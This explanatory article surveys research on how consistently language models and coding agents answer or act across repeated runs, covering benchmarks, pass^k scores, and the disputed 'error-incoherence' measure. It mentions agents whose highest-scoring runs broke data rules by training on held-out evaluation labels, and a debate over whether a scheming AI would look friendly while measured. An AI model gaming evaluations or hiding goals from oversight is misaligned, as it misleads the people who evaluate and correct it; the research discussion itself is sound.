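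A model that gives its most common answer only 90% of the time would still meet that threshold on 74% of questions, even though Pinhanez and colleagues equate the threshold with a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time.

The first exam was MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU with four options per question. The table shows results for six models at temperature 1, in percent. The last column is the share of questions on which the model chose the right option most often in ten runs, with ties counted as right.

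| Model | Answered consistently | Right when consistent | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 11 | 94 | 42.8 | 57 |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 34 | 71 | 46.5 | 49 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 50 | 86 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 87 | 88 | 82.3 | 83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 83 | 80.5 | 80 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 98 | 71 | 67.9 | 70 |

The base model gained 14 points from voting. The small assistant gained about two, and the two models with over 70% accuracy gained almost nothing. Mixtral's two-point gain probably came from one faulty run, since the standard deviation of its scores across the ten runs was 10.5 points, compared with 0.6 or less for the other models.

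Larger models' mistakes were also more consistent. Llama-3-8B-instruct's vote was wrong on 36% of the questions, but the model gave a consistent wrong answer on only 7%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 20% and 16%. About a fifth of the smaller model's failures were therefore consistent, compared with four fifths of the larger model's. Mixtral's vote was wrong on 31% of the questions, and the model was consistently wrong on 29%.

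This makes agreement a poor guide to correctness when comparing models. When the base model gave the same answer at least nine times, it was right 94% of the time, about as often as a well-calibrated model should be. Mixtral repeated its answer that often on nearly every question, but was right on 71% of them.

Agreement also depends on temperature. The models had to reply with the letter of an option, so temperature acted almost directly on the probabilities of the answers. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 turns a 60–40 split between two options into 79–21, which raises the agreement between two runs from 0.52 to 0.67 with no gain in knowledge. For the base Llama model, the same change raised the share of questions answered consistently from 11% to 53%, but the share of those consistent answers that were right fell from 94% to 81%.

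Pinhanez and colleagues report that small models typically answer 50% to 85% of questions consistently, and medium models more than 95%. Those figures are for the temperature at which each model was most consistent, usually 0.3. At temperature 1, consistency on MMLU-Redux ranged from 3% to 50% for small models and from 87% to 98% for medium models.

The gap between the two groups is large at every temperature, but some of it may not be due to size. All three medium models are assistants, while several of the small ones are base models. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions in training. A model that had memorised the answers would be both more consistent and more accurate.

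The second exam, MedQA, has 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. Only small models were tested on it. At temperature 0.3, two assistants from IBM's Granite family, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, both answered 75% of the questions consistently. The larger one was right 43% of the time and the smaller one 30%, so the more capable model was more accurate but no more consistent. The same comparison isn't reliable on MMLU-Redux, because the published results for the 2-billion-parameter assistant are identical at all three temperatures to those for another Granite assistant four times its size, probably through a copying error.

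Training on a subject can matter as much as size. The model medllama3-v20, a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical data, answered 96% of the MedQA questions consistently, with an accuracy of 74%. The general Llama model it came from answered 72% consistently, with an accuracy of 51%. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was not specialised in medicine, answered 79% consistently and was right on only 29% of those, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing. In some models, agreement may come from a habit unrelated to the question, such as favouring one letter.

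### Easy questions and strict scoring

None of these experiments tested a current frontier model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) did, using questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families that each contain an original prompt and three close variants.

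*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a score that Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly in all four runs. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

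Stronger models did much better under the strict rule. Family scores for the 18 models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Weak models could usually solve the tasks too, but not reliably. The 12 models that Kelly and colleagues single out each solved between 98.5% and 100% of families at least once. Some of the rankings are surprising, however. Faisal reports that Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest score of the top five, below Gemini 4 Neon, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

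A model gets credit for a family only if it is right in every run and on every variant, so the drop from about 97% to 86% does not measure randomness alone. A model that always solves three of the prompts and always fails the fourth loses credit for the family, even though its results don't vary between runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. Its strict score was 92.4%, but it would have been only 70% if every attempt had the same chance of success. As with the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench*, this gap means the failures must be concentrated in a few families.

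Its failure rate of 2.2% is equivalent to 12 of the 544 prompts. If it failed the same 12 prompts every time, each in a different family, it would lose 12 of the 136 families and score 91%, with no randomness involved. If it instead failed each of 24 prompts half the time, and those prompts belonged to ten families, the single-try score would be the same and the family score would be about 93%, but all of the failures would come from variation between runs. Both cases are close to the real result, so we can't tell from the two headline scores how much of the gap comes from sampling and how much from the variants. Separating them requires a pass^4 score for each prompt, which counts only repeated runs of identical input.

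The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore contains more questions that models get wrong than a random set of easy questions would, and its failure rates don't carry over to everyday use. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, although at least three of the four raters answered each original prompt correctly.

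Most of the remaining errors are visual. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture may reason carefully from the wrong facts. Whether it repeats the mistake in the next run depends on how it reads the picture, which more reasoning does little to change.

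## Do more capable agents behave the same way from run to run?

More capable agents succeed every time on more tasks, but they are not always more consistent overall. As a model improves, it starts to sometimes pass tasks that it used to always fail, and results vary most between runs on such tasks. To find out whether a model has become more consistent for reasons other than a higher success rate, researchers have to compare models with similar success rates. The few such comparisons give mixed results.

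### Success rate and variation

An agent's attempt at a multi-step task usually counts as a pass (1) or a fail (0). If the agent passes with probability p, the variance between attempts is p(1 − p).

| Chance of passing | Variance | Chance that five runs all end the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 59% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 59% |

When an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcomes become less predictable from run to run. They become more predictable again as the rate rises from 50% to 90%. The same improvement in capability can therefore make agents look more or less random, depending on how hard the tasks are.

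*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild circuits by experimenting with their pins. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each got nearly the same score in both runs, but only because their scores were close to zero. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on a task differed by 15.4 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16.0. When the agents received guidance about a circuit's function, these gaps shrank to 11.0 and 7.1 points, while the gaps of two other models grew. The guidance may have moved the stronger pair's scores towards full marks, leaving less room for them to differ, and the other two models' scores away from zero, leaving more. With 18 tasks and two runs each, the changes could also be due to chance.

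An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents both pass 80% of their attempts. The first has an 80% chance of passing each task, so its pass^5, the chance that five runs of a task all succeed, is 0.8^5, or 33%. The second always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the others, so its pass^5 is 80%.

The difference can be put into one number. If P is the overall success rate, the total variance of the outcomes splits into two parts:

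P(1 − P) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) within tasks

The total is 0.16 for both agents. All of it lies within tasks for the first agent and between tasks for the second, so the within-task share is 100% for one and 0% for the other. This share is a fairer basis for comparing agents than the raw variance, because it allows for the overall success rate. (Hägele and colleagues apply a related split to a model's errors.)

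The average variance within tasks can be calculated from many published results, because it equals pass@2 minus pass@1. If a task's pass rate is p, the chance that at least one of two runs passes is 2p − p², which exceeds p by the variance, p(1 − p). In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent built on GPT-4 made six runs on a set of software bugs. Its score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but it solved 32.7% of the bugs at least once. Pass@1 was 17.9% and pass@2 was 23.9%, so the variance within tasks was 0.06 out of a total of 0.15. About 40% of the variation in outcomes therefore came from differences between runs on the same bug, even though the total score barely changed.

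### A study of 14 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. The February 2026 version covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, an agent passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

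In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Their reliability score covers consistency between runs, but also robustness to rewording and faults, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. All the models had low outcome consistency, meaning they often passed a task in one run and failed it in another. Within a family, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

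The finding depends on how they define consistency. The February version gives each task the score

1 − s² / ( p(1 − p) )

and averages over tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that passed and s² is the sample variance of the five outcomes. They divide by p(1 − p) to remove the effect of accuracy. But the variance of pass-or-fail outcomes on one task is always p(1 − p), apart from a factor of 5/4 that corrects for the small number of runs. The fraction is therefore 1.25 whether one run passed or three did. If all five runs agree, it is zero, thanks to a tiny constant that they add to the denominator. In effect, the formula counts the tasks on which all five runs ended the same way, and an agent that fails everything gets a perfect score.

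A later version, which covers 15 models released up to May 2026, uses (2p − 1)² instead. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is one minus the variance, scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rates a four-to-one split as more consistent than a three-to-two split. Neither formula corrects for accuracy, and the later one gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails.

The arithmetic alone could therefore make small models look more consistent. If a small model passes each task 10% of the time and a large one 50%, the later formula gives the small model a consistency score of 0.64 and the large one zero. Rabanser and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest that some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions probably because the models failed them consistently.

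The researchers had expected consistency to be lowest on questions of medium difficulty. Instead, it rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell steadily for others. The variance curve could also produce this pattern if weak models dropped from middling success rates towards zero and strong ones from high rates towards the middle.

Differences in the order of actions may still be part of the explanation. Agents tended to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order. For example, an agent might charge a customer's card before checking the stock in one run and after checking it in another. Such differences affect the outcome only if some orders lead to failure. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare small and large models on tasks that they pass equally often. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*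 (2026) likewise concludes that consistency adds the most information when success rates are similar.

The temperature settings could also have affected the comparison. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models didn't support this and ran at their default settings. A small model such as GPT-4o mini therefore used greedy decoding, while the reasoning models presumably sampled. This difference can't explain all the results, since reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

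Some of the variation may come from outside the agent. GAIA agents browse the web, where pages can change between runs. In τ-bench, the prompt and the database start the same each time, but another language model plays the customer, and its messages can differ.

### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing bugs

Coding benchmarks leave less room for the environment to vary, because each run starts from the same copy of a program and the same tests check the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each model ran with each of two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. The six combinations each attempted every issue ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

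An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where rounding differences are a likely cause.

Outcomes on individual tasks must vary a great deal between runs to produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the overall score. If the outcomes of the 500 tasks vary independently, the average variance within tasks is 0.015² × 500, or 0.11. This is the variance we would see if 45% of the tasks were coin flips and the rest never changed. The true figure could be lower if something affected many tasks at once, such as a slow server during one run.

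The runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent that opens a different file at the start may end up with a different theory of the bug. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that the same model got very different scores in three runs of one task, handling an employee's grievance. It gives a similar explanation, that each action changes the state of the software and so the situation the agent faces next.

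Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. These figures agree with the standard formula for comparing two averages:

n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ / δ)²

In this formula, n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the gain to be detected. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain requires 8.8 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain requires four times as many, or 35.3. An improvement of a point or two reported from single runs may therefore be noise.

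### One task, hundreds of runs

A total score averages over hundreds of tasks, but someone who gives an agent a single job faces the full run-to-run variation on that job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, using a million flights the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.715.

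The main experiment combined three agent programs with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with a larger model from the same family as one of the first two. The larger model's programs scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller model's. This gap is 7.1 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and when one run of each model was compared, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

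Retraining the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost none of the variation came from training or scoring the programs. The rest must have come from the agents and the models, or from updates by the companies that hosted the models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not try to control for those updates.

The runs also differed in whether they followed the rules. In 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment, the agent's program broke the rules on data, for instance by training on the labelled file reserved for evaluation. These 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. If every run had the same 3% chance of a violation, a test of 20 runs would contain no violations about half the time.

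### Tasks that pass only sometimes

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them in all five runs. That gives a pass^5, the share of tasks passed in every run, of 13.8%, compared with an average of 19.3% for a single run.

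Even so, most of the variation in scores was between tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so 22% of the total was within tasks. That share is low because most of the 87 tasks never passed. The typical task's score barely changed between runs, and the changes were concentrated in about a quarter of the tasks.

The grading did not cause the variation. Sediqin and colleagues graded each task's saved output five times and got the same result for all 108 tasks in the wider study. They also left out runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed test environment. That leaves the agent and the model's servers as the main sources.

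*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) controlled the environment more tightly and tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its 97 tasks are analyses of industrial data, which a program generates from a fixed seed. The agents work in isolated containers with fixed software versions and no network access, so neither web pages nor data can change between attempts. Results still varied between attempts. Depending on the model, agents solved 23% to 37% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, and 10% to 29% in all three.

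One kind of failure was very consistent, though. In 18 of the tasks, a check shows that a manufacturing process is unstable, which rules out the standard calculation of how well the process meets its specifications, so the agent should switch to another analysis. In 216 of the 234 first attempts across 13 models, the agent did the standard calculation anyway, and in only six did it complete the correct procedure. Eleven of the 13 models did not get any of these tasks right three times in a row.

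### Models with similar success rates

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has the clearest comparison, with 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 46.3% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. Both rates are close to 50%, so the total variance P(1 − P) is nearly the same, at 0.25 and 0.24. But GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on only 11.8% of tasks (its pass^20), compared with 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra. If one run succeeded, the chance that the other 19 did too was about 25% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap far too large to be explained by the difference in accuracy.

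These pass^20 figures are slightly too high. The benchmark estimates them by raising each task's success rate to the power 20, so a task with 19 passes in 20 still counts as 0.36 of a success. GPT-5.2 actually passed all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The gap between the models is so large that the comparison still holds.

More accurate models were not always more consistent from run to run. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, behind Claude Opus 5. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

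*E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that change data in live products, has a similar pair of models. Kimi-K3 passed 87.6% of tasks at least once in three runs and 58.8% in all three (pass^3), compared with 83.0% and 57.6% for GPT-5.5. *E-Bench* also reports that reliability nearly collapses in weaker models, but this is weak evidence that they are more random. Pass^3 can't exceed the success rate on a single attempt, so an inaccurate agent must score badly even if it behaves the same way in every run.

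Sediqin and colleagues also applied their method to Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They took five runs per model from a public leaderboard.

| Model | Tasks passed in the first run | Tasks with both passes and fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 28 (42%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 20 (30%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 24 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 18 (27%) |
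| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 28 (42%) |

Both newer versions varied less than the ones they replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 29% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 71%, so they are useful to compare because P(1 − P) is the same for both. Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 18 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on 28. But Claude Fable 5.1, which passed nearly as many tasks as Opus 5.5, varied as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error overlap, and the leaderboard entries used different scaffolds and settings.

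On Agents' Last Exam, the order of the two Opus models was reversed. Claude Opus 5's score moved between bands (pass, partial credit or fail) on 22% of 50 tasks, and Opus 5.5's on 38%, although each had passed 20 of the tasks in its original run. A repeat of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests caution about differences of this size. In one set of runs, 25% of its 87 tasks changed band, but in a second set, with the same settings and 50 of the same tasks, 46% did. Five runs per task are too few to measure an agent's consistency precisely, and a hosted model may change between sets of runs.

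## Are the failures of more capable models increasingly random?

In some tests, random failures make up a larger share of a more capable model's errors, mainly because the total shrinks. As models improve, the errors they repeat in every run can fall faster than the errors that vary between runs. Hägele and colleagues found signs of this on the hardest questions in two of three model families, and the opposite on easy questions. Their stronger result is that a model's errors differ more between runs the longer it reasons or acts. Critics dispute what their measure of randomness means, and a later reanalysis of the same data found that ordinary measures of consistency improve with model size.

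### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues split the error on each question into bias, the part that repeats across runs, and variance, the part that differs between them. Statisticians usually apply this split to a model they retrain many times, but here the model stays fixed and only its outputs vary.

On a multiple-choice question, let f(c) be the probability that one run assigns to option c, and let g be the right option. The model's error is the average loss over runs:

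Error = −E[ ln f(g) ]

E stands for the average over runs. (The equation in the paper omits the minus sign, without which the error would be negative.) The next step is to define a typical output. Average the log-probability of each option, take the exponential, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

m(c) = exp( E[ ln f(c) ] ) / Z, with Z = Σ_c exp( E[ ln f(c) ] )

Rearranged, this says that E[ ln f(c) ] = ln m(c) + ln Z. For the right option, it gives

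Error = −ln m(g) − ln Z

The term −ln m(g) is the loss the model would have if every run produced the typical output, so it is the bias. The term −ln Z is the variance. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the typical output to the individual runs, E[ D(m ‖ f) ], so it is zero if all runs are identical.

Suppose there are two options and two equally likely outputs. One output gives the right option a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1. The error is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or 1.20 nats. The geometric mean of each option's two probabilities is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Z is the sum of these means, 0.6, and dividing by it gives a typical output of 0.5 for each option. The bias is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the variance is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The table shows two other cases.

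| Probability of the right option in the two outputs | Error | Bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error on a set of questions that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues calculate it by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if every error repeats exactly and 1 if the model's typical output is always right. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't measure how many errors a model makes.

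For programming tasks, they used squared error on each unit test that a fix has to pass. If an agent's fix passes a test in 24 of 30 runs, the average error is 0.20, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so variance's share of the error is 80%. For a single test, this share always equals the pass rate. An agent that gets better at passing a test it sometimes fails therefore becomes more "incoherent" on that test by definition.

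### The models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues did this work in the summer of 2025. The main commercial models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open ones were Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Today's strongest systems are far more capable than any of these.

The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 5,700 questions from MMLU. They also attempted the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 messages or one hour per attempt. Finally, they answered questions about topics such as being shut down or having their goals changed. Some of these had no answer options and no right answer from which to calculate bias. For these, Hägele and colleagues had a separate model turn each answer into a list of numbers, and measured how far apart the lists were.

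Each question or task got at least 30 runs. In a check with o3-mini on GPQA, the averages over all questions stabilized after about 30 runs, although figures for individual questions may need more.

Some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than from sampling. In most of the GPQA and MMLU tests, the prompt included a few example questions, and the model answered each test question three times with each of ten different sets of examples. A model that always answered A after one set and always answered B after another would have high variance even if sampling never changed its answer. The main figures combine both sources. The safety questions and software tasks don't have this problem, because every run of a given question or task started from the same prompt.

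### Longer reasoning and less repeatable errors

To study the effect of reasoning length, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average number of tokens a model wrote before answering, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On the software tasks, it rose with the number of actions, most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest, and less steeply for o4-mini. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence, and it rose with reasoning length at nearly the same rate, although the larger models were more accurate.

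Answers to the open-ended safety questions also tended to vary more as the reasoning got longer. In one case, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every run.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but almost the same accuracy. The result was similar for software tasks, where they measured length in actions instead of tokens.

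One critic accepts this correlation but argues that it may come from the questions rather than the models. A short plausible argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them, so longer runs would give more varied answers whichever model produced them. Long runs may also be a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause, if a model that is undecided between two answers writes more before it settles on one.

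An experiment with reasoning budgets, which control how much a model reasons, makes it less likely that longer reasoning itself makes errors more random. Higher budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a higher budget gives a model more opportunity to backtrack and correct itself. They looked for evidence by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and higher counts came with more error-incoherence on MMLU, so these results don't support the explanation.

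Averaging many runs reduces variance far more dependably. The researchers ran o4-mini 320 times on each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs, and compared the groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If bias and variance both start at 0.10, averaging 32 runs cuts variance to about 0.003, and its share of the error falls from 50% to 3%. Nearly all the remaining error is bias, which repeats from run to run. Agents often can't use this method because they can't undo an action and try it again.

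### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To compare models by size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as size increased, so the errors of larger models were more repeatable. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster and error-incoherence tended to rise, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. The results on GPQA were similar. On both benchmarks, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

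When the same test was repeated on two other model families, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with model size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

The fall on easy questions may partly reflect mistakes in the benchmark. The calculation assumes that the answer key is always right, but MMLU contained errors that led researchers to publish a corrected version, MMLU-Redux, which Pinhanez and colleagues used. If the key to a question is wrong, the calculation counts a strong model that gives the true answer every time as biased. As real errors become rarer, these questions make up a larger share of the measured errors.

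### Small models trained to optimise

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that improves a quantity step by step. This optimiser looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. A hand-written version produced 20,000 paths towards the bottom, and the models learned to predict its next step as a string of digits. Each trained model then used its own predictions to take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

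In this experiment, bias is how far the average end point lies from the true minimum, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Both shrank as the models grew, but bias shrank much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The models used greedy decoding, so the variance in end points came from different starting points, not from variation between repeated runs from the same point. The models were also trained on only one objective, so the experiment can't show which of several objectives a model would learn.

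*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) raises a different objection, that the smallest models missed the minimum because they couldn't follow the path to it, not because they were heading somewhere else. This kind of bias reflects a lack of ability, while the fear about advanced AI is that it will have the wrong goal and be able to reach it. Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory and co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the distinction was unclear, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. Sohl-Dickstein also defended the use of toy systems because patterns in how their losses change with size often hold for much larger models. That is true of total loss, but the experiments were supposed to test whether it also holds for the balance between bias and variance, and the language models gave mixed results.

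### What the word "incoherent" suggests

Much of the controversy comes from the name of the measure. People are ordinarily called incoherent when their statements or aims don't fit together. RobertM argues that the paper defines incoherence as a ratio of two kinds of error, then draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary meaning. By that definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, as Sohl-Dickstein agreed.

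A commenter from the authors' side, replying below RobertM's post, conceded that the word had caused confusion and proposed the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The commenter explained that coherence can also refer to how few errors a model makes, or to whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another. The paper's abstract originally used "incoherence" and now uses "error-incoherence".

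RobertM also asks about a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.8% of its error is variance, but the model is almost always right. RobertM sees no reason to rule out that such a model would coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would differ between copies of the model and over time. Sohl-Dickstein makes an exception for models trained directly on a harmful goal.

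The two sides also disagree about whether these measurements could detect a schemer, an AI that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein says that a schemer would fail in the same way every time, so its failures would show up as bias. RobertM answers that it would look friendly, and possibly incoherent, as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is right that a schemer's harmful actions would be consistent, but a benchmark can record them only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test.

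The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Language models are dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next by a rule, and very few of all possible dynamical systems work steadily towards a fixed goal. RobertM's post includes a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which notes that very few of them produce grammatical English either. Training doesn't choose systems at random, so the rarity of a property is weak evidence about whether a trained model will have it. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work for every property they want, including the reliable pursuit of a goal. The rarity of goal-directed systems can't settle whether training gets a model to pursue goals reliably before it gets it to pursue the right ones, which remains an open question.

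Hägele and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They divide bias into a failure to meet the training objective and a mismatch between that objective and what the developers wanted, and they believe their tasks had no meaningful mismatch. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect the mismatch to make up most of the error as models improve, because better training removes the other kinds of error but not this one.

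### Did incoherence rise with size?

RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM thinks the increases in Qwen3 are noise.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that the relationship was clearly positive in two of three settings. Those two are the toy optimiser and the 2023 survey of people's impressions. But only the third setting measures how a language model's answers vary between runs, and its results were mixed.

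Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post after the criticism. They now report an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and call the result on long tasks their most robust finding. They still say that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals the AI was not trained to have, but they describe the results as only "a piece of evidence" for this.

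### Why an accurate model can score as incoherent

Eight months after the first criticisms, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) identified a problem in the measure. When a model answers with a single letter, as the open models did, the calculation treats the model as certain of its answer. It gives the chosen option a probability of almost 1 and each of the others about 10⁻¹² rather than 0, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Each wrong answer adds a loss of about 27.6 nats, and a right answer adds almost nothing.

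The geometric mean exaggerates whichever answer is most common. If one option gets 18 votes out of 20 and another gets two, the typical output favours the first by about four billion to one. Writing p(g) for the share of runs with the right answer, p(m) for the share with the most common answer, and L for the loss of 27.6, Graham and colleagues show that approximately

Error = (1 − p(g)) L

Bias = (p(m) − p(g)) L

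Variance = (1 − p(m)) L

When the most common answer is right, p(m) equals p(g), so the bias disappears and nearly all of the error counts as variance. Two sets of 20 runs show the effect:

| Runs | Error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 right, 2 wrong | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | About 1 |
| 2 right, 18 with the same wrong answer | 24.9 | 22.1 | 2.8 | 0.11 |

The two models are equally consistent, since two runs of either one match 82% of the time. But the model that is usually right gets nearly the highest possible incoherence score. Graham and colleagues also used the code that Hägele and colleagues released to score a made-up question with nine runs and three options. The score was 0.94 when each option got three votes, and 0.997 when the right answer got four and the others got three and two. A slight tendency to be right therefore made the model look more incoherent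 than one that guesses.

Error-incoherence is a rough guide to whether trying again after a failed run would help. In the first case, another attempt will probably succeed, and in the second, it will probably fail in the same way. But trying again tends to help more when a model is more accurate, so error-incoherence can rise with capability even if the model's answers become steadier.

Suppose that two models answer ten questions 20 times each. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on four questions and is right in 16 of 20 runs on each of the other six. It departs from its most common answer in 24 runs and is wrong in 104, so its error-incoherence is 24/104, or about 0.23. The large model gives the same wrong answer every time on one question and is right in 18 of 20 runs on each of the other nine. It departs from its most common answer in 18 runs and is wrong in 38, so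 its error-incoherence is 18/38, or about 0.47. The large model's error-incoherence is about twice as high even though its answers are more consistent.

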